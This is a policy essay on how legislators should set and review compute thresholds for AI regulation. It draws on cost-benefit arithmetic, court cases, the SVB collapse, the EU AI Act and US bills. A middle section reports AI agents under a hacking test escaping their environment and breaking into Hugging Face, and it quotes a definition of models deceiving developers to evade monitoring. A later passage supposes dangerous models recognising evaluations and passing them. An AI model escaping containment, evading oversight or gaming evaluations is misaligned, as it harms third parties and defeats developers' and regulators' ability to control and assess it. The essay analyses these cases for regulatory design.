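Suppose a dangerous model would do 200 units of harm and the duty would prevent all of it. For a light duty with a burden of 1 unit, D is 199, and the duty is worth imposing once the probability of danger exceeds 1/200, or 0.5 percent. For a heavy duty with a burden of 50 units, D is 150, and the probability has to exceed 50/200, or 25 percent.

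B + D is the total harm prevented, so applying the rule means checking whether the burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Judge Learned Hand made the same comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), when he considered whether a barge owner had been negligent in leaving the barge unattended.

The 0.5 percent figure is too low for light duties because it assumes that filing a form always prevents the harm. If notifying a regulator prevented only one in twenty of these harms, it would prevent 10 units on average, and the required probability would rise to 10 percent. If it prevented one in fifty, the required probability would be 25 percent, the same as for the heavy duty. A light duty should have a lower cut-off only if it prevents more harm per unit of burden than a heavy one.

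### Two cut-offs for fifty models

Legislators choose a cut-off value for the indicator because they cannot look up the probability that a given model is dangerous. The duty applies to every model above that value. If 10 of 50 models are dangerous, a low cut-off might flag 40 models, including all 10 dangerous ones, while a high cut-off might flag eight, six of them dangerous. The table adds up the errors for the light duty (B = 1, D = 199) and the heavy one (B = 50, D = 150).

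| Models covered | Harmless models burdened | Dangerous models missed | Cost of errors, light duty | Cost of errors, heavy duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 1,990 | 1,500 |
| The 8 above the high cut-off | 2 | 4 | 798 | 700 |
| The 40 above the low cut-off | 30 | 0 | 30 | 1,500 |
| All 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2,000 |

The low cut-off is much better for the light duty, and the high one is better for the heavy duty. For the heavy duty, the low cut-off is no better than having no law at all. The same indicator can therefore justify two cut-offs, a low one for light duties and a high one for heavy duties. (The last two columns cannot be added together, because a harm that the light duty has already prevented is no longer there for the heavy duty to prevent.)

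The choice between the two cut-offs depends on the 32 models that fall between them. Four of these are dangerous, or 12.5 percent, which is far above the 0.5 percent needed to justify the light duty and well below the 25 percent needed to justify the heavy one. If the heavy duty applied to all 40 models above the low cut-off, of which 10 are dangerous, it would break even compared with having no law, but only because the gains from the eight models above the high cut-off would offset the losses on the other 32. A drafter who looked only at the overall rate of 25 percent could miss those losses, which is the same problem as in the transit police study.

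### Harms that are hard to value

D is the least certain number in the calculation, but legislators can avoid guessing it by working out how large it would have to be to justify the lower cut-off. In the example, moving from the high cut-off to the low one burdens 28 more harmless models and catches four more dangerous ones. The move is worthwhile if 4 × D is greater than 28 × B, which means D must be more than seven times B. People who disagree widely about the size of a catastrophe may still agree on whether D exceeds that threshold.

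Sometimes even that is impossible. Suppose a duty costs $1 million a year for each model and would prevent 10 percent of catastrophes that each cause $1 billion in damage. It would avert an average of $100 million in damage per catastrophe that would otherwise happen, so it is worth imposing on models with more than about a 1 percent yearly chance of causing one. The hypothetical record of 30 large models discussed earlier was compatible with any yearly risk from zero to 4.9 percent, so it could not show whether the risk exceeds 1 percent. Past losses may also be a poor guide to D, since Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve.

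The rule is also less suited to irreversible harm, because it relies on averages. Averages make sense for a government that faces many moderate risks, since good and bad luck roughly cancel out, but they make less sense for a harm that nobody could repair. Treating D as unlimited would reduce the required probability to zero, and the rule would then halt every model, including a spam filter. It seems better to consider which decisions officials can reverse. Halting a harmless model permanently might cause a loss of 50 units, while halting it for a year might cause a loss of 10. If officials could find out within that year whether the model was dangerous, the required probability would fall from 25 percent to 5 percent. This lower threshold is justified only if the developer survives the year, because a temporary halt becomes permanent for a start-up that runs out of money.

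Lost innovation belongs in B, but drafters can easily leave it out because it doesn't appear as an expense in anyone's accounts. If an audit costs 1 unit but leads one in twenty developers of harmless models to abandon something worth 100 units to its users, the average burden is 6 units. The required probability then rises from 0.5 percent to 3 percent, which is still low but six times the figure based on compliance cost alone.

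The rule also adds together burdens and harms that fall on different people. The developer pays for the audit, while most people harmed by a cyberattack would never have dealt with the developer. If a company expected to bear only a tenth of the 200 units of harm, it would find the light duty worthwhile above 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent. It would never find the heavy duty worthwhile, because it would take on 50 units of burden to avoid at most 20 units of harm to itself. This is a good reason not to let companies choose the thresholds in their own safety frameworks, even if they are honest about the risks.

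### Young men and beer in Oklahoma

Minimizing the total harm from both kinds of error can also be unfair to the people who suffer that harm. In the 1970s Oklahoma let women buy beer with 3.2 percent alcohol at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended this as a traffic safety measure. Among people aged 18 to 20, police had arrested 2 percent of the men and 0.18 percent of the women for driving under the influence.

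In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the law denied men equal protection. Young men were about 11 times as likely as young women to be arrested for drunk driving, but only 2 percent of them had been. Justice Brennan wrote that 2 percent was "an unduly tenuous 'fit'" if maleness was to serve as a proxy for drinking and driving.

The error-cost rule gives a less certain answer, because it depends on how much drunk driving the law prevented. Suppose one drunk driver does 100 times as much harm as the law does to one sober man who wants a beer. If the law prevented every offence, the required probability would be 1 percent. Men are above that and women are below it, so the rule would support the distinction that Oklahoma drew. But the law only prohibited sales to young men and did not stop them drinking beer that someone else had bought, and none of the state's surveys measured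 the danger of 3.2 percent beer as opposed to alcohol in general. If the law prevented one offence in ten, the required probability would be 10 percent, and the rule would not justify the law for men either.

Justice Rehnquist dissented, and would have applied the lenient rational-basis test that a compute threshold would normally face. The majority reviewed the law more strictly because it classified people by sex, but the same arithmetic applies to AI. A study could find that models above a threshold are 11 times as likely to be dangerous as models below it, even if 98 percent of the models above it were harmless. Drafters need to know what share of covered models are dangerous, which they cannot work out from a ratio between two groups alone.

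### A bank below the line

By one account, American bank regulation erred in the other direction. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter standards on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Many regional banks complained that the threshold treated them like Wall Street giants. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate in 2015 to raise it. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, but in 2019 it chose fairly light requirements for most of them.

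Silicon Valley Bank's assets then tripled, from about $70 billion at the end of 2019 to more than $210 billion two years later. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, found the bank's managers primarily at fault. It also found that supervisors had been slow to see how serious the problems were and slow to act on them, and that the lighter requirements and a shift towards less assertive supervision had made their work harder. The older rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could sell quickly. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9 percent short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023, which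 would have given supervisors an earlier reason to intervene.

Others doubt that the threshold mattered much. The Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time modelled crises in which interest rates fell, so they would probably not have revealed the bank's main weakness. The liquidity rule covered withdrawals over 30 days, but these customers tried to withdraw their money in two. Supervisors also already knew of problems at the bank, which had 31 unresolved findings against it when it failed. On this evidence, the higher threshold looks like a contributing cause, but nobody can measure how much it contributed without knowing what would have happened in 2022 under the old rules.

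Whichever side is right, two details matter for AI law. The Federal Reserve had the legal power to apply stricter standards to a bank of this size but did not use it, so the European Commission's similar power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP should be given little weight until the Commission uses it. The rules also reacted slowly to growth, because they measured size as a four-quarter average and then allowed time to comply. The bank would not have faced its first stress test under the new system until 2024, a year after it failed.

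The case also shows a bias in the politics of thresholds. Banks above the $50 billion line paid to comply every year and could tell Congress how much, but the people who would lose from a higher line did not know who they were until a bank failed. AI developers are in the same position as the banks, so legislators will hear more about over-inclusion than under-inclusion, even when under-inclusion is worse.

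### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

The American debate over cut-offs in 2026 centred on two training-compute thresholds, 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which uses 10^26, and called that threshold a starting point. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that since June the company has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who made this public on 4 December, argued that a 10^26 threshold alone may miss quite capable models, including most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, instead of relying only on the size of one training run.

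David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has led the opposition. In October he objected to a bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

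Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened the first of these points. If some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they exceeded 10^25 by a factor of less than ten, rather than a hundred. Other companies may well use 10^27, but most keep their totals secret, so the figure is hard to check.

His point about small companies is stronger, and a rough calculation gives an idea of its size. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 percent of that. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take

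10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10^26. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. Few start-ups can spend $140 million on one training run, but a good number can raise $14 million. If the price of computation fell by 30 percent a year, the cheaper run would cost less than $5 million after three years. Sacks is therefore right that a fixed threshold will reach smaller companies over time, though "most of Silicon Valley" is a stretch, since most technology companies adapt or rent somebody else's model and never train a large one.

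McCandlish said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds. That might ease suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors. The claim is plausible as far as the number of models goes, but it does not address Sacks's complaint about the cost relative to a company's size.

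Whether 10^25 FLOP is too low depends mostly on the duty it triggers. The dispute is over models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and nobody has published what share of them is dangerous. Even a very small share would justify requiring a short transparency report. Congress is considering much heavier duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, with the power to block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. If such a bill used 10^25 FLOP as its only cut-off for both reporting and approval, Sacks's objection would be convincing against the approval requirement but weak against the reporting requirement.

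Congress's decision could also affect California. The California Department of Technology recommends updates to SB 53's definitions and must align them with any definition in federal law, as far as the state law's purposes allow. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same number, although only the legislature could change California's threshold.

### Revenue floors as a remedy

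The usual way to protect small companies is a revenue floor, such as the $500 million test in the state laws. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the first version of that test, with a lower floor, to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

The example of the 50 invented models shows when this helps. Suppose 20 of the 30 harmless models above the low cut-off belong to companies below the revenue floor, as do two of the 10 dangerous models. With the floor, the law burdens 10 harmless models and misses two dangerous ones.

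| | Cost of errors, light duty | Cost of errors, heavy duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off, no revenue floor | 30 | 1,500 |
| Low cut-off with revenue floor | 408 | 800 |
| High cut-off, no revenue floor | 798 | 700 |

The floor nearly halves the cost of the heavy duty's errors but makes the light duty's errors more than 13 times as costly, because two missed catastrophes outweigh the saved paperwork. The three state laws are broadly consistent with this result, since they apply the revenue test only to the heavier duties.

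A revenue floor works well only if companies with little revenue rarely build dangerous models, and revenue is a poor sign of whether a company will build one. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Under California's statute, the floor is meant to reach "well-resourced" developers, which in the ordinary sense includes a company with that much money. A test based on spending or money raised would cover such a company even if it had no revenue.

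The floor also has the delay that affected Silicon Valley Bank. California uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. It might have released several leading models during 2027.

The Governor of California has moved towards covering all AI companies. The November recommendations would set baseline standards for them, require independent safety testing through training, development and deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The shutdown power needs no cut-off, because it burdens a developer only when officials have evidence of an emergency. But if independent testing at every stage costs about as much as the heavy duty in the example, applying it to all 50 models would be the worst choice in the table, and the state would need to scale the testing to the size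 of the company or the abilities of the model.

### How many models each line would cover

The burden of a lower threshold depends on how many models it adds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how much computation the world will devote to AI and how developers will divide it among training runs. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, each with 90 percent confidence. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would therefore roughly double the number of models covered. They also expected the number of models added above each threshold to grow every year, which supports Sacks's "eventually".

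Their figures allow a rough test of the lower threshold. Suppose it adds 100 models, each needing a transparency report costing $200,000, an invented but fairly generous figure. The total of $20 million would be worth paying if the reports together had more than a 2 percent chance of preventing one billion-dollar catastrophe. If the duty were an audit at $2 million a model, the total would be $200 million and the chance would have to exceed 20 percent. Reasonable people could believe that the reports have more than a 2 percent chance, but it would take a good deal of evidence to show that the audits have more than a 20 percent chance.

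It is hard to say how well the forecast is holding up. Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and outside estimates that October put only a few above 10^26. Those counts fit both rapid and slower growth, and they rest on public estimates of compute, which Anthropic's disclosure has put in doubt. If other companies have also learned to get more capability from less compute, the forecast for 10^26 will probably turn out too high, and more of the models that matter will fall between the two thresholds.

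Europe could supply a better count, because the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A complete list would show how many models sold in Europe are covered by the 10^25 threshold, but not how many exceed 10^26 unless the Commission also published compute totals or ranges.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would solve Sacks's problem of a threshold that reaches ever smaller companies. But if the largest run is now 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks's figure implies, the moving threshold would be 10^26 FLOP and would miss most of this year's Claude models. The rule limits how many companies carry the duty but does nothing to ensure they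 are the right ones.

### Whether the compute line excluded the Hugging Face break-in

McCandlish gave one concrete example, according to 凤凰网. He said that relying only on the higher threshold of 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The public record does not support this claim, at least not in that simple form. If the claim is right, it is the best evidence so far that the American cut-off has already failed to cover a serious event.

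OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills. KQED reported that they "were told to hack" but not to leave the test environment. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that existing disclosure rules did not cover the event and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold".

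That phrase could equally refer to compute or to the harm. SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds, and the statute's text in the AGORA archive includes a fourth.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
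| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Almost certainly not. The known damage was far below the statutory level |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No. Control was lost, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

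The first three rows would exclude the break-in even if OpenAI had trained the models with 10^28 FLOP. The compute threshold could have mattered only if the models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and their conduct met the fourth definition. OpenAI has not published the compute totals, and it is debatable whether the agents deceived the company or merely went unnoticed. McCandlish may have information that isn't public, but based on what is public, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably not have made the incident reportable.

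OpenAI's own proposals support the same conclusion. It asked California to cover models that are still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. As Constantin describes it, the request concerns the kind of event and the stage of development, not the compute threshold. Herbosch argues that the EU's AI Act did require OpenAI to report the break-in. But the Act has both a lower compute threshold and a different definition of a serious incident, so comparing it with California's law can't show which difference led to the reporting duty.

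California still had a remedy despite the gap in SB 53. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to it (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and this one concerns an incident that OpenAI chose to reveal, which another company might not do.

Under the error-cost rule, a compute cut-off seems mostly unnecessary for incident reports. A developer whose models never break into anything has nothing to report, so the duty costs it very little, however large its models are. Officials also don't need to predict which models are dangerous, because a break-in has already shown that the model is. Monitoring every training run closely enough to notice an escape is far more expensive, so a cut-off still makes sense for monitoring. California could require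 any developer that knows of a break-in to report it, but require active monitoring only above a compute threshold or after a model has done well on a cheap hacking test.

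## Deciding what crossing the line does and when it is reviewed

Legislators who set a cut-off must also decide what happens to a model that exceeds it. They might require an audit of every such model, or only require officials to examine it more closely. A weak indicator can be good enough to trigger a closer examination, because officials can then correct some of the indicator's mistakes.

### Four ways to use a cut-off

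Under a fixed rule, such as California's, every developer above the cut-off has the duty. A rebuttable presumption also imposes the duty, but a developer can avoid it by proving that its model does not pose the risk. Under a filter, the developer must report the model and submit it for evaluation, and the heavier duty applies only if the result is worrying. Under case-by-case designation, officials pick individual models and give their reasons, so no cut-off is needed.

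| | Who must prove what | How long it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Officials prove that the indicator exceeds the cut-off | Almost no time | Harmless models above the line have no way out, and dangerous ones below it owe nothing |
| Rebuttable presumption | Officials prove the value, then the developer proves the absence of risk | The duty starts at once, but release can take months | Small developers cannot afford the proof, and a large one may win with weak tests |
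| Filter, then evaluation | The developer reports the value, then an evaluator looks for the danger | Weeks or months per model | The evaluation misses the danger, or ends after the developer has started using the model |
| Designation | Officials prove that this model meets the criteria | Months per model | Officials never act, or act on criteria that nobody else knows |

The 50 invented models used earlier to compare cut-offs show how much this choice can matter. Ten are dangerous, and the low cut-off covers all ten along with 30 harmless ones. Applying the heavy duty to a harmless model counts as a loss of 50 units, and missing a dangerous one counts as a loss of 150.

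Suppose rebutting the presumption costs 5 units per model, and the developers of 20 harmless models and one dangerous model do so. The filter's evaluation costs 2 units per model, catches nine of the ten dangerous models and wrongly flags three harmless ones. Officials who designate models can afford ten investigations at 5 units each, which identify six of the dangerous models.

| | Harmless models burdened | Dangerous models missed | Cost of the procedure | Total cost |
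|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 10 | 1 | 105 | 755 |
| Filter, then evaluation | 3 | 1 | 80 | 380 |
| Designation | 0 | 4 | 50 | 650 |

The filter costs about a quarter as much as the fixed rule with the same indicator and cut-off, but this advantage depends on a good evaluation. If half the dangerous models recognized the test and passed it, the filter would miss five and its total cost would rise to 980. That is more than the cost of the presumption, designation, or a fixed rule at the high cut-off (700).

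Like Heim and Koessler, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute as a filter, with a mechanism for updating the threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the duties to grow over time, from giving notice of a training run to assessing risk and perhaps getting a regulator's approval before training starts. But he assumed that progress would keep depending on more compute, and wrote that major improvements in algorithms would make his proposals much less compelling. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that such improvements have been made. They weaken the case for requiring approval more than the case for requiring notice.

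Designation can reach models that a compute threshold misses. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. But a power without clear criteria is hard to contest, because developers don't know what they would have to prove. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in its *Frontier AI Framework* that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria".

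### The European procedure in order

The EU's AI Act uses both a presumption and designation. The company in the opening example plans to train a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The planned compute triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities in Article 51. Within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, the company must send the Commission the information that shows this, so the notice will probably be due before training ends.

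The company can also contest the classification. The European Commission's text of Article 52 lets it submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company has the burden of proof, and if it fails, the Commission must reject its arguments. The article sets no deadline for that decision. The timing is also awkward, because the company must submit its arguments with the notification, when it may not yet have a finished model to test.

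The Commission can designate a model that the presumption doesn't cover only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It judges this by the criteria in Annex XIII, such as size and reach, and it can amend those criteria. According to *Recital 113*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can also designate models whose providers failed to notify it.

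A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only if it gives detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives this right only to providers of designated models, so a company whose model exceeded the compute threshold in 2024 does not have it, even if the model is now far behind the most advanced ones.

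The Commission can solve that problem for many models at once by changing the threshold. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, which is a reason to raise it. The European Parliament and the Council of member states have three months to object to a change, and can extend that period by another three.

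Providers that break the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These measures require a further decision about the model, so high compute alone does not lead to a recall.

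### Whether capability is enough

The AI Act does not make clear what a provider has to disprove. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as carrying systemic risk. But Article 52 lets the provider argue that the model presents no systemic risk, which the Act defines as also requiring a significant impact on the EU market.

Suppose the company in the example supplies its model only to 40 weather services. If capability is all that matters, its small number of customers is irrelevant. If systemic risk matters too, the company could argue that a fault in the model could not spread widely. (The Commission might reply that thieves could steal the model and use it for something else.)

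The wording of Article 51 favours the first reading. It lets the Commission designate a model for its "capabilities or an impact", but the route through compute mentions only capabilities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary by its researchers, likewise describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. However, under the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, a model that meets the capability threshold is only presumed to carry systemic risk, and a provider can normally rebut a presumption. Together, these provisions best fit a reading in which the Commission does not have to prove systemic risk, but the provider can try to disprove it.

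Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models at all, because ordinary models can also cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination. They warn that the compute threshold may overlook small systems embedded in critical infrastructure while covering large models that few people use. They point out that systemic risk in finance depends more on how failures spread between institutions than on the properties of any one institution.

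Hacker and colleagues think Annex XIII does not solve this, because the underlying definition still refers to the most advanced models. The Commission may have more room under the words "or an impact" than they acknowledge, but it would have to test that in a real case. A legislature that copies the European procedure should specify whether a developer must disprove the capability, the harm, or either one.

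### What had happened by late 2026

The European Commission had not changed the 10^25 compute threshold in its text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026, even though legislators had just amended other parts of the Act through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In February, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave the systemic-risk criteria low priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

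By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the 10^25 threshold within months. The main complaint in Europe is that this threshold covers too many models. Anthropic, however, recommends the same number to American legislators because 10^26 covers too few.

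There was also no confirmed case of a provider rebutting the presumption or of the Commission designating a model. There may have been some, since the Commission and a provider can exchange arguments in private, but anyone relying on these safeguards has no public record of how they work in practice.

### Who can change the American thresholds

California's Department of Technology begins making yearly recommendations on 1 January 2027, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, these recommendations replaced the rulemaking power that earlier drafts gave the Attorney General, so every change now has to go through the legislature.

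Even a prompt response would take a year. If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and a bill follows SB 53's timetable of a September signature and a January start, the threshold will apply from January 2028. By then, at the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency discussed earlier, developers would need only a sixth as much compute to reach the same ability.

New York's legislature can amend the RAISE Act at any time. Its quick rewrite in early 2026 was a negotiated correction to a new law rather than a regular review, so it is weak evidence that later updates will be as fast. Developers should not assume that California's yearly cycle applies in New York. They should check whether the amended act lets its regulator recommend or make changes.

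Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's system would not work at the federal level. States such as California pass hundreds of substantive bills a year, but Congress can take years to update a law even when there is general agreement that it needs updating. The group therefore wants a federal agency to be able to change which models and developers the law covers. An agency could act faster than Congress, but an administration that dislikes the law could also narrow it without a vote. Legislators can limit that risk by listing the grounds on which the agency may act.

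In a November 2026 report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and public bodies check it. The department's review of the threshold needs the same disclosure and checking, because it depends on compute totals and test results that the companies hold.

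### Covering the company instead of the model

Another way to keep a trigger from going out of date is to measure something that changes more slowly than AI models do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering large developers based on how much they spend. Its sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Counting planned spending avoids the delay in California's revenue test.

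Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a bank's safe product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's own processes fail. Similarly, an employee might sabotage an AI developer's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a secret training method. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled agent without dangerous biological knowledge and the other is weaker but has that knowledge.

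They also list questions that officials must answer to apply a compute threshold. If a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computing used to run it count as training compute? If states answer differently, the same threshold could cover different models in different states. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities gives developers a reason not to look for them.

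A company-based rule avoids some of these disputes. If each release of a new model requires a report, someone has to decide whether an updated model is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and report major decisions between those regular reports.

A company seems unlikely to escape a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts can already treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. California's revenue test already counts affiliates together.

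They take more seriously a second objection, that dangerous abilities could spread to many smaller developers. They reply that the leading companies would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. This gap in coverage may already be large. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a company could pay for five training runs of 10^26 FLOP, spend another $200 million on staff and experiments, and still be $100 million below the line.

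Spending is also a proxy, with its own measurement problems. Accountants would have to decide how much of a technology company's research budget counts as AI research. The sample clause depends partly on whether the developer aims at abilities comparable to typical human cognition, and a developer's aims are open to dispute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators could track large pretraining runs by the scarce chips and energy they needed. Regulators would lose some of that advantage with a test based on a company's accounts.

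A spending test is a sensible basis for duties that concern the whole company, such as security, internal governance and regular reports. It cannot show that a particular model needs safeguards, so it should not replace tests of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, as an intermediate step, a hybrid in which training one model above a compute threshold triggers company-wide duties. California's law already resembles this. Ball and Ramakrishnan have both been cautious about which duties to attach. Ball later worked in the White House and has since joined OpenAI, which their proposal would cover.

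### A model clause for a provisional indicator

Legislators can use an indicator before they have good evidence for it if the law also requires that evidence to be collected and acted on. Accelerated drug approval works similarly. The clause below is an original draft that uses training compute as a filter. A legislature would have to choose its own numbers.

1. This section seeks to identify general-purpose AI models that can give substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon or a serious cyberattack. Training compute is a provisional indicator of that ability.
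2. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Authority within 14 days and let it run the tests in the Schedule. The Authority may require safeguards only for a model that reaches a score listed there.
3. The Authority may apply paragraph 2 to a model below the cut-off if it publishes evidence that the model may have the ability in paragraph 1.
4. Each year the Authority must also test 30 models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, or all of them if there are fewer. It pays for these tests. Developers must give it access and report every tested model's training compute, counting method and release date.
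5. By 1 March each year, the Authority must publish the share of tested models above and below the cut-off that reached a listed score, and the uncertainty in each share.
6. Within six months of that review, the Authority must move the cut-off or replace the indicator by regulation if (a) more than 10 percent of the tested models below the cut-off reached a listed score, (b) fewer than 2 percent of those above it did, or (c) another indicator would find at least as many such models while covering fewer others.
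7. If the Authority is more than six months late with a review, its right to test models under paragraphs 2 and 4 stops until it publishes the review. The duty to notify and the power in paragraph 3 continue. A developer that has withheld data remains subject to every duty.

The first paragraph names the target so that reviewers know what the indicator has to predict. This matters because legislators keep adding targets. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November Newsom proposed a cap on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Evidence that compute predicts skill at cyberattacks would not justify using compute as an indicator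 of recursive self-improvement.

Paragraph 2 keeps the automatic duties light because compute alone does not justify heavier ones. Paragraph 3 covers efficiently trained models, but only after the Authority produces evidence.

Without paragraph 4, the Authority would test only models above the line, so it would learn almost nothing about the models it misses. If it tested 30 models below the line and none reached a listed score, the true share of models below the line that would reach one would be under about 9.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That is just enough to show that the share is below the 10 percent in paragraph 6. With 20 models, the limit would be about 14 percent. The calculation treats the models as independent, so the Authority should choose them from as many developers as it can.

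Paragraph 5 sets a yearly review date because training methods improve quickly. The FCC's triggers for telephone prices had no such date, and the agency suspended them for inaccuracy eleven years after a court had upheld them.

The grounds in paragraph 6 let developers know in advance what would change the rule, and they leave the Authority less room to expand or weaken the law for other reasons. They also help the Authority defend a change in court, where it would have to connect its decision to the facts. The 10 and 2 percent figures are placeholders, and legislators should set them by comparing the burden of a test with the harm it might prevent. If grounds (a) and (b) both applied, moving the cut-off would be pointless and the Authority should replace the indicator.

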